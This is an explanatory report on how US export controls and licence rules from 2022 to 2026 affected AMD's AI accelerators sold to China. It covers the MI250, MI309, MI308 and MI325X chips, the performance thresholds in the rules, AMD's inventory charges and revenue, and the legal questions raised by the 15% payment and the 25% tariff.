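# Lisa Su, AMD and US export licences for AI chips sold to China, 2022 to 2025

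## The 2022 and 2023 export rules and the blocked MI309

Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad, and to whom. In 2022 the United States extended its controls to AI accelerators sold to China. These are the data-centre chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. American officials argued that such chips would help China modernise its armed forces and extend its surveillance. The controls mainly affected two American chip designers: Nvidia, which dominated the market, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which was trying to break into it.

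AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and servers, and pays other firms to manufacture them. Lisa Su, an electrical engineer, became its chief executive in 2014 and now also chairs the board. AMD sells its AI accelerators under the name Instinct, with model numbers such as MI100, MI250 and MI300. In 2022 these accelerators were a small business for AMD, especially in China. According to Lee and Hawkins's 2024 Bloomberg article, *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip*, Nvidia held a large share of the Chinese market before the controls and AMD had a smaller presence. Soon after the first controls, Anton Shilov wrote in *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*, for Tom's Hardware, that AMD sold few accelerators and that most of them went into supercomputers in the United States and Europe.

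### How a US export licence works

Most American goods are exported without a licence. When a licence is required, the exporter must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules, and may not ship until BIS approves. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments before it decides. The requirement usually applies to a product, but it can also apply to a buyer. In 2019 BIS put AMD's joint ventures with the Chinese company Higon on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. AMD reminded investors of the listing in its report for the third quarter of 2022.

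BIS can approve a licence application, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or return it without action. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report to investors, AMD warned that a licence might be temporary or carry terms that the company could not or would not fulfil. A licence requirement is not a ban, but it can come close to one in practice, depending on the review policy, which is the standard officials apply to applications. They may review each sale case by case, with no fixed leaning, or apply a presumption of denial, which means they start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the sale.

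Thea Kendler ran export administration at BIS when the first chip rule appeared. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters that a presumption of denial would apply to most sales under the new controls. Officials would consider non-commercial uses of the product, the risk that it would reach the Chinese military, and whether the buyer could get an equivalent from another country. Approval remained legally possible, but a company could hardly plan a product line around getting it.

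Facilities in China that belong to American or allied companies got the milder case-by-case review. For accelerators, the type of review depended on where the company had its headquarters, according to an October 2022 client alert from the law firm WSGR. In 2023, after reading reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, BIS extended the licence requirement to buyers outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. A Chinese company's German subsidiary, for example, now needs a licence for a chip that a German-owned firm can buy without one.

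BIS can create a licence requirement by publishing a rule, which binds every exporter. It can also send a single company a notification letter, which officials call an "is informed" letter, saying that a named product now needs a licence. Such a letter works quickly, binds only the company that receives it, and becomes public only if someone discloses it. At Kendler's briefing, a questioner pointed out that AMD and Nvidia had received letters, while the manufacturers that build the same chips into computers had not. Kendler replied that BIS could not comment on whether it had sent any particular letter.

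### The August 2022 letter

AMD disclosed its letter on 31 August 2022. In *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip*, Nellis (2022) reported for Reuters that American officials had told the company to stop exporting its best AI chip to China. An AMD spokesman gave a narrower account than the headline, saying that new licence requirements prevented the company from shipping the MI250 but that it believed the older MI100 was unaffected. AMD did not expect a material effect on its business. Nvidia, under similar requirements, warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

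Tom's Hardware, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported that AMD's staff in China had heard the licence requirement also applied to the MI250X, a slightly faster version of the MI250. The requirement did not cover the smaller MI210. In its third-quarter report, AMD told investors that it could not ship the MI250 or MI250X to China or Russia "without a license". Much of the later confusion about AMD's chips in China comes from omitting that condition, as the phrase "told it to stop shipping" does.

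### The October 2022 rule

Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the letters with a public test. It released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October, and the provisions on chips took effect on 21 October. The rule required a licence for China if a chip both scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, excluding volatile memory (working memory that is erased when the power goes off).

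The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. Since 2023 the official name of the score has been total processing performance, or TPP.

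The rules included a condition on bandwidth because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to pass results to each other constantly. Developers benefit less from fast arithmetic if the connections between chips are slow.

By AMD's published figures, the MI250 and MI250X met both conditions, while the MI100 and MI210 fell far below the TPP threshold of 4,800. The MI250 has a peak of 362.1 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 5,800 (362.1 × 16). The MI250X reaches 383 trillion, for a TPP of about 6,130. AMD lists eight links of 100 gigabytes per second each on these two chips, or 800 in all, which meets the bandwidth condition. The MI100 reaches 184.6 trillion operations, for a TPP of about 2,950, and the MI210 reaches 181 trillion, for about 2,900. Nvidia's standard accelerator at the time, the A100, reaches 312 trillion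 and has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. BIS has not published the August letter, but AMD's reading of it in August fits the threshold in the October rule.

A chip has a score for each bit length it supports, and the highest one counts, whatever kind of work the chip does best. This matters for AMD because its accelerators of that generation were unusually good at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulation. The MI210 performs 45.3 trillion matrix operations per second at 64 bits, and 45.3 × 64 is again about 2,900.

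The 2022 rule was also unclear about which bit length to use. It specified the longest input or output of an operation, but AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. A strict reading would use 32 bits, which would double the MI210's score to about 5,800. The rule still would not have covered the chip, because its three links carry only 300 gigabytes per second, but commenters complained to BIS that there were several ways to calculate the score. BIS agreed, and in 2023 it chose the longest input to the multiplication.

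### The October 2023 rule

Nvidia got around the 2022 rule's bandwidth condition by making versions of its accelerators for China that kept their computing power but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips the first rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It issued a revised rule a year after the original, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The new test dropped bandwidth, as the National Law Review noted, and added a measure called performance density.

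Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only logic dies with the three-dimensional transistors of modern manufacturing count towards the area (a die is a single piece of silicon, and a large accelerator may contain several). The new measure was meant to stop buyers from getting round a limit on total computing power by purchasing more and smaller chips. For example, if a designer splits a processor with a TPP of 7,200 into three equal parts, each scores 2,400, well below a limit of 4,800, but a customer who buys all three gets the original computing power. Each part has the same density as the original chip, so a limit on density still applies to it.

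For data-centre chips the rule created two tiers:

- **Upper tier:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the density; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporting chips in either tier to China requires a licence. Applications generally face a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for certain items. Data-centre chips in the lower tier may instead qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS of a planned sale, and BIS and other agencies have 25 calendar days to review it. If they do not object, the exporter can ship the chip without a licence. Sales to military users do not qualify, and neither do data-centre chips in the upper tier.

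The MI250 and the MI300X, the flagship of the series AMD launched in December 2023, both belong in the upper tier on TPP alone. AMD rates the MI300X at 1,307.4 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, more than four times the limit.

The MI210 has a TPP of 2,896, so its tier depends on its density. It would fall outside both tiers only with a density below 1.6, which would require more than 1,810 square millimetres of logic silicon (2,896 ÷ 1.6). The MI210 has one processor die, and chipmakers cannot print a single die much larger than about 860 square millimetres. It would fall in the upper tier if the die were smaller than 489 square millimetres. The usual published estimate is about 724, which gives a density of 4.0 and puts the chip in the lower tier. By the same calculation, the MI100 is also in the lower tier, with a die of about 750 square millimetres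 and a density of 3.9. AMD could sell both chips to China freely in the autumn of 2022, but from November 2023 each needed either a licence or a notification to which officials raised no objection.

| Chip | Peak operations per second at 16 bits (trillions) | TPP | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI100 | 184.6 | 2,954 | No licence needed | Lower tier |
| MI210 | 181 | 2,896 | No licence needed | Lower tier |
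| MI250 | 362.1 | 5,794 | Licence needed | Upper tier |
| MI250X | 383 | 6,128 | Licence needed | Upper tier |
| MI300X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | Not yet on sale | Upper tier |

All these figures are for dense arithmetic. Data sheets often also list a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule does not use it.

The 2023 rule also restricted some of AMD's programmable chips, whose circuits customers can rearrange after manufacture. AMD had acquired this product line when it bought Xilinx in February 2022. In its annual report for 2025, AMD listed certain Versal chips from the line, along with certain Instinct chips, as products it could not send to China or to Chinese-owned customers abroad without a licence.

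A designer could sell a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 to Chinese data centres without a licence or notification if its density stayed below 3.2, which required about 750 square millimetres of silicon. For a chip with a TPP just under 4,800, the density had to stay below 1.6, which required about 3,000 square millimetres. Reducing an MI300X to the lower score would have meant giving up almost nine tenths of its computing power. The MI300 series had some room between the two scores, because each chip combines many dies and their areas add up.

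### The MI309

By early 2024 AMD had more reason to care about China than in 2022. It had just launched the MI300 series and announced record quarterly sales of Instinct chips in its January results (AMD, 2024). Su had told investors in August 2023 that she saw room within the rules for products made for China. AMD had given no details of any such chip when Bloomberg reported in early March 2024 that one existed.

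AMD had designed an accelerator with lower performance than the ones it sold elsewhere, to fall within the export limits, and had hoped the Commerce Department would let it sell the chip to Chinese customers. American officials said the chip was still too powerful and AMD would need a licence from BIS. Lee and Hawkins attributed this to people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named and who called the chip the MI309. AMD had no immediate comment, and BIS declined to comment. AMD's shares fell 3% before the market opened.

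Bloomberg did not report what form AMD's request took. It may have been a notification under the 2023 exception, since an exporter whose notification fails must apply for a licence, which is what AMD was told to do. It may equally have been a request for BIS to classify the chip, or an informal conversation.

The chip's specifications are unknown too, so nobody outside can calculate its TPP or density. In *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test*, Shilov started from the MI300A, a sister chip of the MI300X that performs 1.96 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,700. He suggested that AMD might have lowered the clock speed, switched off some of the processing units or left out whole dies. Under the 2023 rule, a slower clock or disabled units reduce the TPP but not the area, so density falls in proportion. Leaving out a die also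 removes its area from the calculation, so density falls by less or not at all.

"Too powerful" could mean that the MI309 exceeded one of the published thresholds, perhaps because AMD and BIS calculated the density differently, or that it stayed below all of them but still worried officials. BIS can require a licence in the second case too, and AMD warned investors in its report for 2025 that products below the current thresholds might need one.

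It is also not publicly known who the customer was or whether AMD ever applied for a licence. Lee and Hawkins pointed out that the customer's identity could have influenced the decision of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on a licence. The lack of any public record of an application proves little, because American law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential. BIS cited that obligation when a commenter asked for fuller statistics on pending, returned and conditional licences.

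On Bloomberg's evidence, officials refused to let AMD sell the MI309 without a licence, but no one has reported that they refused to grant one. Many accounts nevertheless describe the chip as blocked, and some go further. Shilov's headline describes it as failing a licence test, although Bloomberg's evidence indicates that there had been no such test. The article also describes the 2023 rule as strictly prohibiting sales above the threshold, though it correctly mentions that AMD still needed a licence.

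The word "blocked" is still partly defensible. The general policy was a presumption of denial, so AMD had poor odds of getting a licence, and any application would have taken time while Chinese buyers had alternatives. Tencent and Baidu had said that their stocks of Nvidia chips would last another year or two, and Huawei was developing its own accelerators. If AMD dropped the MI309 for these reasons, the licence requirement had the effect of a ban, although no one had issued one. The evidence shows only that the chip was held up. The China-specific chip that AMD did go on to sell was the MI308, another version of the MI300.

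## The April 2025 licence requirement on the MI308 and what it cost

The MI308 is an accelerator that AMD designed for Chinese customers, based on the MI300X. AMD has published little about its specifications, but the 2023 rule gives an idea of how powerful it could be. The usual estimates give the MI300X about 2,400 square millimetres of logic silicon, made up of eight processor dies of about 115 each and four dies of about 370 each that connect them to one another and to memory. If the MI308 has the same dies, its density stays below 1.6 as long as its TPP is below about 3,840 (2,400 × 1.6), which is less than a fifth of the MI300X's score. AMD could sell such a chip to Chinese data centres without a licence or a notification. If the TPP were somewhat higher, AMD could still have used the notification procedure.

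The 2023 rule set no limit on the speed of a chip's memory, which matters more for running a finished AI model than for training a new one. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits the system more than processing speed does. Nvidia used this gap in the rule for the H20, its chip for China. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was about 15% of that of the H100, Nvidia's standard accelerator from 2022, but it could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, against 3,350 for the H100. AMD's MI300X reads 5,300 gigabytes per second, and AMD could weaken the chip's processors without slowing its memory.

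### The new criterion

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, Nvidia disclosed on 15 April. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. Officials had explained that such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had thus brought back the bandwidth test it dropped in 2023 and made it stricter. A chip with high bandwidth now needed a licence even if it lacked high computing power.

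AMD did not disclose a criterion for the requirement. A Commerce Department spokesman said the new requirements applied to the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents, which suggests that officials held Nvidia and AMD to the same standard. The Financial Times reported the most specific numbers, which Intel had given its Chinese customers. They would need licences for chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700. If the same numbers applied to AMD, an accelerator with the MI300X's memory would have had to lose almost three quarters of its memory bandwidth to avoid the requirement.

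### AMD's filing of 16 April

AMD told investors about the requirement in a filing the day after Nvidia's. The requirement covered exports of the MI308 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under US arms embargoes. It also covered sales to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of those places. AMD expected to apply for licences but warned that "there is no assurance that licenses will be granted". It estimated that the requirement could lead to charges of up to about $800 million for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

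AMD's shares closed more than 7% lower that day, according to CNBC's *AMD expects $800 million hit from U.S. chip restrictions on China*. Nvidia expected a charge of about $5.5 billion, nearly seven times as large as AMD's. AMD's charges were for a possible loss on MI308 chips that it might not be able to export. CNBC's article described the charges as being "for exporting" the MI308, which wrongly suggests a fee on exports.

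### The charge and the lost revenue

AMD's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended version of its annual report for 2025, explains how such a charge works. AMD normally values its inventory at what it cost to make. If it expects to recover less than that, it writes the inventory down to the lower amount and adds the difference to its cost of sales. This immediately reduces gross profit (revenue minus cost of sales), even though AMD has sold nothing and paid nothing to the government. The MI308 charge also covered purchase commitments, which are supplies AMD had already agreed to buy.

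On its earnings call of 6 May 2025, AMD estimated that, separately from the inventory charge, the requirement would reduce its revenue for the year by about $1.5 billion, including about $700 million in the second quarter. The remaining loss of about $800 million, expected in the second half, equals the inventory charge only by coincidence. The charge appears in AMD's accounts, but the $1.5 billion was a forecast of sales AMD would have made under the old rules, so nobody can check it against actual sales.

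Adding the two figures together would exaggerate the damage. Suppose a company has chips that cost $800 million to make and would have sold for $1.5 billion. Selling them would have earned a gross profit of $700 million, while writing them off loses $800 million, so the export restriction leaves the company $1.5 billion worse off. A total of $2.3 billion would count the cost of the chips twice. AMD's real figures may not match this example exactly. For instance, AMD might have had to make more chips to reach $1.5 billion in sales, in which case it lost the revenue but avoided the cost of making them.

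### The second quarter of 2025

In its first-quarter results, AMD (2025) forecast second-quarter revenue of about $7.4 billion, almost the same as in the first. Without the estimated $700 million reduction, the forecast would have been about $8.1 billion. AMD expected an adjusted gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 43% including the $800 million charge, or about 54% without it. AMD's adjusted figures leave out items such as stock compensation and the costs of past acquisitions, but not the charge.

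The forecast of the margin proved accurate. In its report for the third quarter, AMD (2025) gave these figures for the second:

- Revenue was $7,685 million and adjusted gross profit was $3,326 million, a margin of 43%.
- Adding back the $800 million charge raises the gross profit to $4,126 million and the margin to 54%.

The charge also caused AMD's operating loss of $134 million for the quarter under standard accounting rules. Without it, AMD would have made an operating profit of $666 million. The charge is less visible in AMD's net income, which was $872 million, because that quarter AMD also released $853 million it had set aside for a tax dispute.

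The effect on sales is known less precisely, because AMD did not publish MI308 revenue for the first half of the year. Revenue from its data-centre business, which includes server processors as well as accelerators, fell from $3.7 billion in the first quarter to about $3.2 billion in the second. Su told analysts that the export restrictions had effectively ended MI308 sales to China and that AMD was also moving to a new generation of accelerators. The licence requirement therefore accounts for some of the fall, but not necessarily all of it.

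### The fourth quarter and the reserve release

AMD had no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter. By the time it reported those results on 4 November, it had received some licences but still left the MI308 out of its fourth-quarter forecast. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported from the earnings call that AMD was still assessing demand and had partly finished chips in stock.

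AMD then sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China before the end of December. In its full-year results, AMD (2026) also reported a reserve release of about $360 million, which reversed part of the second-quarter charge and left a net charge of about $440 million for 2025. The release is separate from the sales revenue and corrects an earlier estimate of what AMD's inventory and commitments were worth.

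| Quarter | AMD's total revenue | MI308 sales to China | Charge or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $7,438 million | Not published | None |
| Q2 2025 | $7,685 million | Not published | Charge of about $800 million |
| Q3 2025 | $9,246 million | None | None |
| Q4 2025 | $10,270 million | About $390 million | Release of about $360 million |

AMD calculated that the sales and the release together added $430 million to its gross profit for the fourth quarter. If $360 million came from the release, the sales contributed about $70 million, or 18% of their revenue, which is far below AMD's usual margin. The $430 million also exceeded the revenue from the chips. Gross profit on a chip cannot exceed its price, even if the chip cost nothing, so at least about $40 million of the release must have related to something other than the chips sold that quarter, such as purchase commitments or chips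 that AMD now expected to sell later.

MI308 sales also pushed AMD's quarterly revenue above its forecast. AMD had predicted $9.6 billion, plus or minus $300 million, and reported $10.27 billion. Without the MI308 sales, revenue would have been $9.88 billion, just below the top of the predicted range. The adjusted gross margin was 57%, or about 55% without the sales and the release.

Over the year, the charge, the release and the fourth-quarter sales together reduced AMD's gross profit by about $370 million (800 − 430). The $390 million in sales also recovered part of the revenue AMD had expected to lose. Subtracting it from the May estimate leaves a shortfall of about $1.1 billion, but this figure is rough because the estimate may have been too high or too low.

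### How much AMD depended on China

Although the licence requirement was expensive, AMD's total revenue grew 34% in 2025, to $34.6 billion. The net charge of $440 million equalled 1.3% of that revenue, and the $1.5 billion that AMD had expected to lose equalled 4.3%. Fourth-quarter MI308 sales made up 1.1% of the year's revenue.

In 2024, customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about $6.2 billion of AMD's revenue, or 24%, compared with about 13% of Nvidia's in its financial year to January 2025. Most of AMD's Chinese revenue came from products the April requirement did not cover, such as processors for personal computers and servers. The figures are based on customers' billing addresses, so they include chips that Chinese manufacturers put into computers and sold abroad.

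The loss was serious for AMD's accelerator business. Su had told investors that AMD's revenue from data-centre AI products exceeded $5 billion in 2024. The company expected to lose $1.5 billion of MI308 sales in less than nine months of 2025, so the chip must have been a substantial part of its plans for the business.

### MI308 sales in 2026

In February 2026 AMD forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales to China for the first quarter, about 1% of the $9.8 billion it expected in total revenue. It had sold roughly four times as much in the fourth quarter of 2025. In May AMD (2026) reported total first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion, about $450 million above the middle of the forecast range, but the total is not enough to tell whether the MI308 did better or worse than expected.

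In its second-quarter results, AMD (2026) mentioned the MI308 only to explain the charge it took a year earlier, and its third-quarter forecast gave no figure for the chip. AMD had said in November 2025 that its forecast included no MI308 revenue, but it did not say so in August 2026, so some sales may have continued. Any sales were probably too small to make much difference to a forecast of $13 billion.

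AMD's growth by then came from other products. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion. Data centres accounted for $8.5 billion of that, almost twice as much as a year earlier. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, attributes the increase in data-centre revenue to demand for server processors and the launch of the MI450 series of accelerators. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, all American companies, as the first large customers for the new accelerators. AMD's data-centre revenue for the quarter was about $4.2 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase nearly three times as large as the sales the company had expected to lose to the MI308 requirement in the whole of 2025.

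## The licences granted from 2025 and the 15% payment

Three months after the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the MI308 to China, it signalled that it would allow some sales. On 15 July 2025 AMD said it planned to restart sales to China. According to Bloomberg Law's *AMD Says It Will Restart MI308 Sales to China After US Review* (2025), the United States had said it would approve the sales. The AMD spokesman in the same article said only that the Commerce Department had told the company its licence applications would move forward for review.

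AMD therefore had no permission to ship anything in July. It still had to get licences, find buyers and deliver the chips, which took about five months.

| Stage for the MI308 | Date | AMD's position |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department agrees to review applications | 15 July 2025 | No permission to ship |
| BIS grants licences | From August 2025, according to a US official | Permission to supply certain customers |
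| Chinese customers order | Not published | AMD was still assessing demand on 4 November |
| Chips ship | End of the financial year, which closed on 27 December 2025 | About $390 million in revenue |

Nvidia's earlier dealings with the government had helped AMD. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. AMD's weaker assurance came a day later. Bloomberg Law described the change as a reversal by an administration that had insisted for weeks that chip controls were not up for discussion. Relations with China were improving at the time, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

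The Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing H20 licences on 8 August, two days after Huang met Trump again. A US official told the newspaper that BIS had also started issuing licences for AMD's chip. AMD has not published how many it received or when. According to TrendForce, Su said on AMD's November earnings call that the company had some licences but that the situation was fluid. AMD told investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report from August 2026, that the licences covered "certain China-based customers" and that it began shipping at the end of its 2025 financial year.

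### The 15% payment

On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China, as a condition of the licences. Trump confirmed the outline the next day. He told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20% and Huang had bargained him down to 15%.

Trump described negotiating with Huang, not Su. AMD probably received the same terms because the government had treated the two companies' chips alike since April. Charging only one company would also have given its competitor an advantage in China. The White House press secretary said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics, and that it might extend to other companies.

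A year later AMD still described the payment as something US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving. The government had not published a regulation establishing it, so there is no public definition of the revenue that counts, no due date and no procedure for paying. AMD also warned investors that any request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. Su said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay, but no payment is publicly known.

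AMD sold $390 million of MI308 chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, on which the 15% payment would be $58.5 million. Because the payment is charged on revenue, its effect on profit depends on the margin. At a gross margin of 54%, it would take a little over a quarter of gross profit. The fourth-quarter sales contributed only about $70 million to gross profit, so the payment would take more than four fifths of that, unless AMD had already included it in its costs.

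### Legal objections to the payment

The US Constitution forbids export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this clause to a charge for maintaining harbours. The government called it a fee for services, but exporters paid a percentage of the value of their cargo regardless of how much they used the harbours. The court ruled unanimously that the charge was a tax and that exporters did not have to pay it. The 15% payment has the same legal weakness, because it rises with the price of the chips and is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence.

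The government could argue that the payment is part of a bargain rather than a compulsory tax, because AMD and Nvidia agreed to it and no company has a right to an export licence. But the companies could not sell the chips without the government's permission. If officials could avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes by making payment a condition of that permission, they could tax any export that needs a licence.

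The government could also argue that the clause does not apply to these chips, because AMD's manufacturer makes the MI300 series in Taiwan. American export rules cover the chips wherever they are, but a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is not exported from an American state. This argument is stronger than the appeal to consent, although it would fail for any chips that pass through the United States.

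The payment may also conflict with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers. The Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Defenders can argue that the payment applies to later sales, not to the application, but that is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's report that the companies agreed to pay in order to get their licences.

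The objections may be hard to bring to court. AMD and Nvidia have the clearest grounds to sue because they would bear the cost, but they depend on the US government for future licences.

### China's response

Chinese officials did not welcome the return of the weakened American chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Bloomberg reported in August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The campaign also affected AMD's accelerators, though it was unclear whether any official notice mentioned the MI308.

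AMD still made sales to China at the end of the year, so this discouragement was not a complete ban. It forecast only about $100 million for the following quarter, which suggests that demand was limited or that the authorities were letting few chips in. AMD told investors in August 2026 that MI308 sales depended on customer demand and China's import controls as well as American licences.

AMD also warned that it might come under conflicting legal obligations. In 2026 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued regulations on supply-chain security (Decree 834) and on foreign laws that extend to China (Decree 835). They widen the authorities' powers to investigate and restrict foreign companies that help carry out foreign export controls. AMD could therefore face penalties in China if it refuses to supply a Chinese customer because American rules forbid the sale.

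### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, while AMD was preparing its first MI308 shipments, Trump announced that the United States would allow much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and similar products, to go to approved customers in China. BIS implemented the decision with a rule that it announced on 13 January 2026 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The announcement named AMD's MI325X, a successor to the MI300X with more and faster memory.

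The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip's TPP must be under 21,000, and its total memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The MI325X only narrowly meets the new limits. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists its TPP as 20,800 and its memory bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes per second, against 15,832 and 4,800 for the H200. AMD could therefore apply to sell a chip with about 31% more computing power than Nvidia's. The new TPP limit is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 that had been the threshold for the upper tier since 2023. If the MI308's TPP is below about 3,840, as its likely silicon area suggests,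 the MI325X has at least five times the MI308's computing power.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet conditions on supply, customers and testing:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from products for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
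- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.

The chips must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), concluded that designs made solely for export do not qualify. The MI308 appears to be sold only in China, so it would be excluded even though it is far below both limits. The new policy favoured standard products, whose American sales also determine how many a company may send to China.

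The milder review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. To qualify for the milder review, a chip made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States before it goes to China.

### The MI325X licences and the 25% tariff

In February 2026 the US government granted AMD some licences to ship the MI325X to certain Chinese customers. The licences require the chips to be inspected in the United States first, and AMD reported that they would be subject to a 25% tariff when they entered the country. In August AMD still did not know whether China would allow any of the chips in.

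Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026, after an investigation under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. In December 2025 he had said the government would receive 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the BIS rule brings the chips through the United States, where the government can collect the money through the tariff. Chips imported to support American supply chains and manufacturing capacity are exempt.

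| | 15% payment | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chip | MI308 | MI325X |
| Charged on | Revenue from licensed sales to China | Value of the chips on entering the United States |
| Basis | Expectation that officials expressed in August 2025 | Presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 |
| Published legal instrument | None by August 2026 | Yes |

The 25% tariff applies to the value of the goods, although MeriTalk describes the government's share as 25% of the profit. On a chip with an import value of $20,000, the tariff is $5,000. If AMD's profit on that chip before the tariff were $8,000, 25% of the profit would be $2,000.

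The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15% payment because the Constitution permits taxes on imports. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, since it falls on chips that enter the country only to be re-exported. Because the tariff applies before the chips leave for China, AMD also risks owing it on chips that it brings into the United States for inspection and that China then refuses to admit.

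### The licence records of November 2026

The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing information that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

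Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 H200 and MI325X chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, through 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The tables from BIS, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes, list these approvals for AMD:

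| Buyer | AMD chips approved | Status on 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |
| Oriental Power Holdings, a subsidiary of the internet company Tencent | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |
| Beijing DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |
| Kuaishou, a short-video company | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |

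These approvals add up to 300,000 chips, or 34% of the total. To ship them all, AMD would have to supply at least 600,000 MI325X chips to US customers, because of the 50% limit. The status "Approved, not shipped" is consistent with AMD's MI308 sales in late 2025, since the records cover only the H200 and the MI325X.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee in July 2026 that shipments to China had begun but had been "very few". They were probably Nvidia's. Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping the H200 to China. AMD had told investors in August that it did not know whether China would allow imports of the MI325X.

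Reports differ on why so few chips shipped. Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Tom's Hardware, in *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*, blamed processing delays at BIS. A shortage of licensing staff can explain why applications are still waiting, but it does little to explain why so few approved chips shipped. For those chips, Lutnick's account fits better with AMD's uncertainty about Chinese imports.

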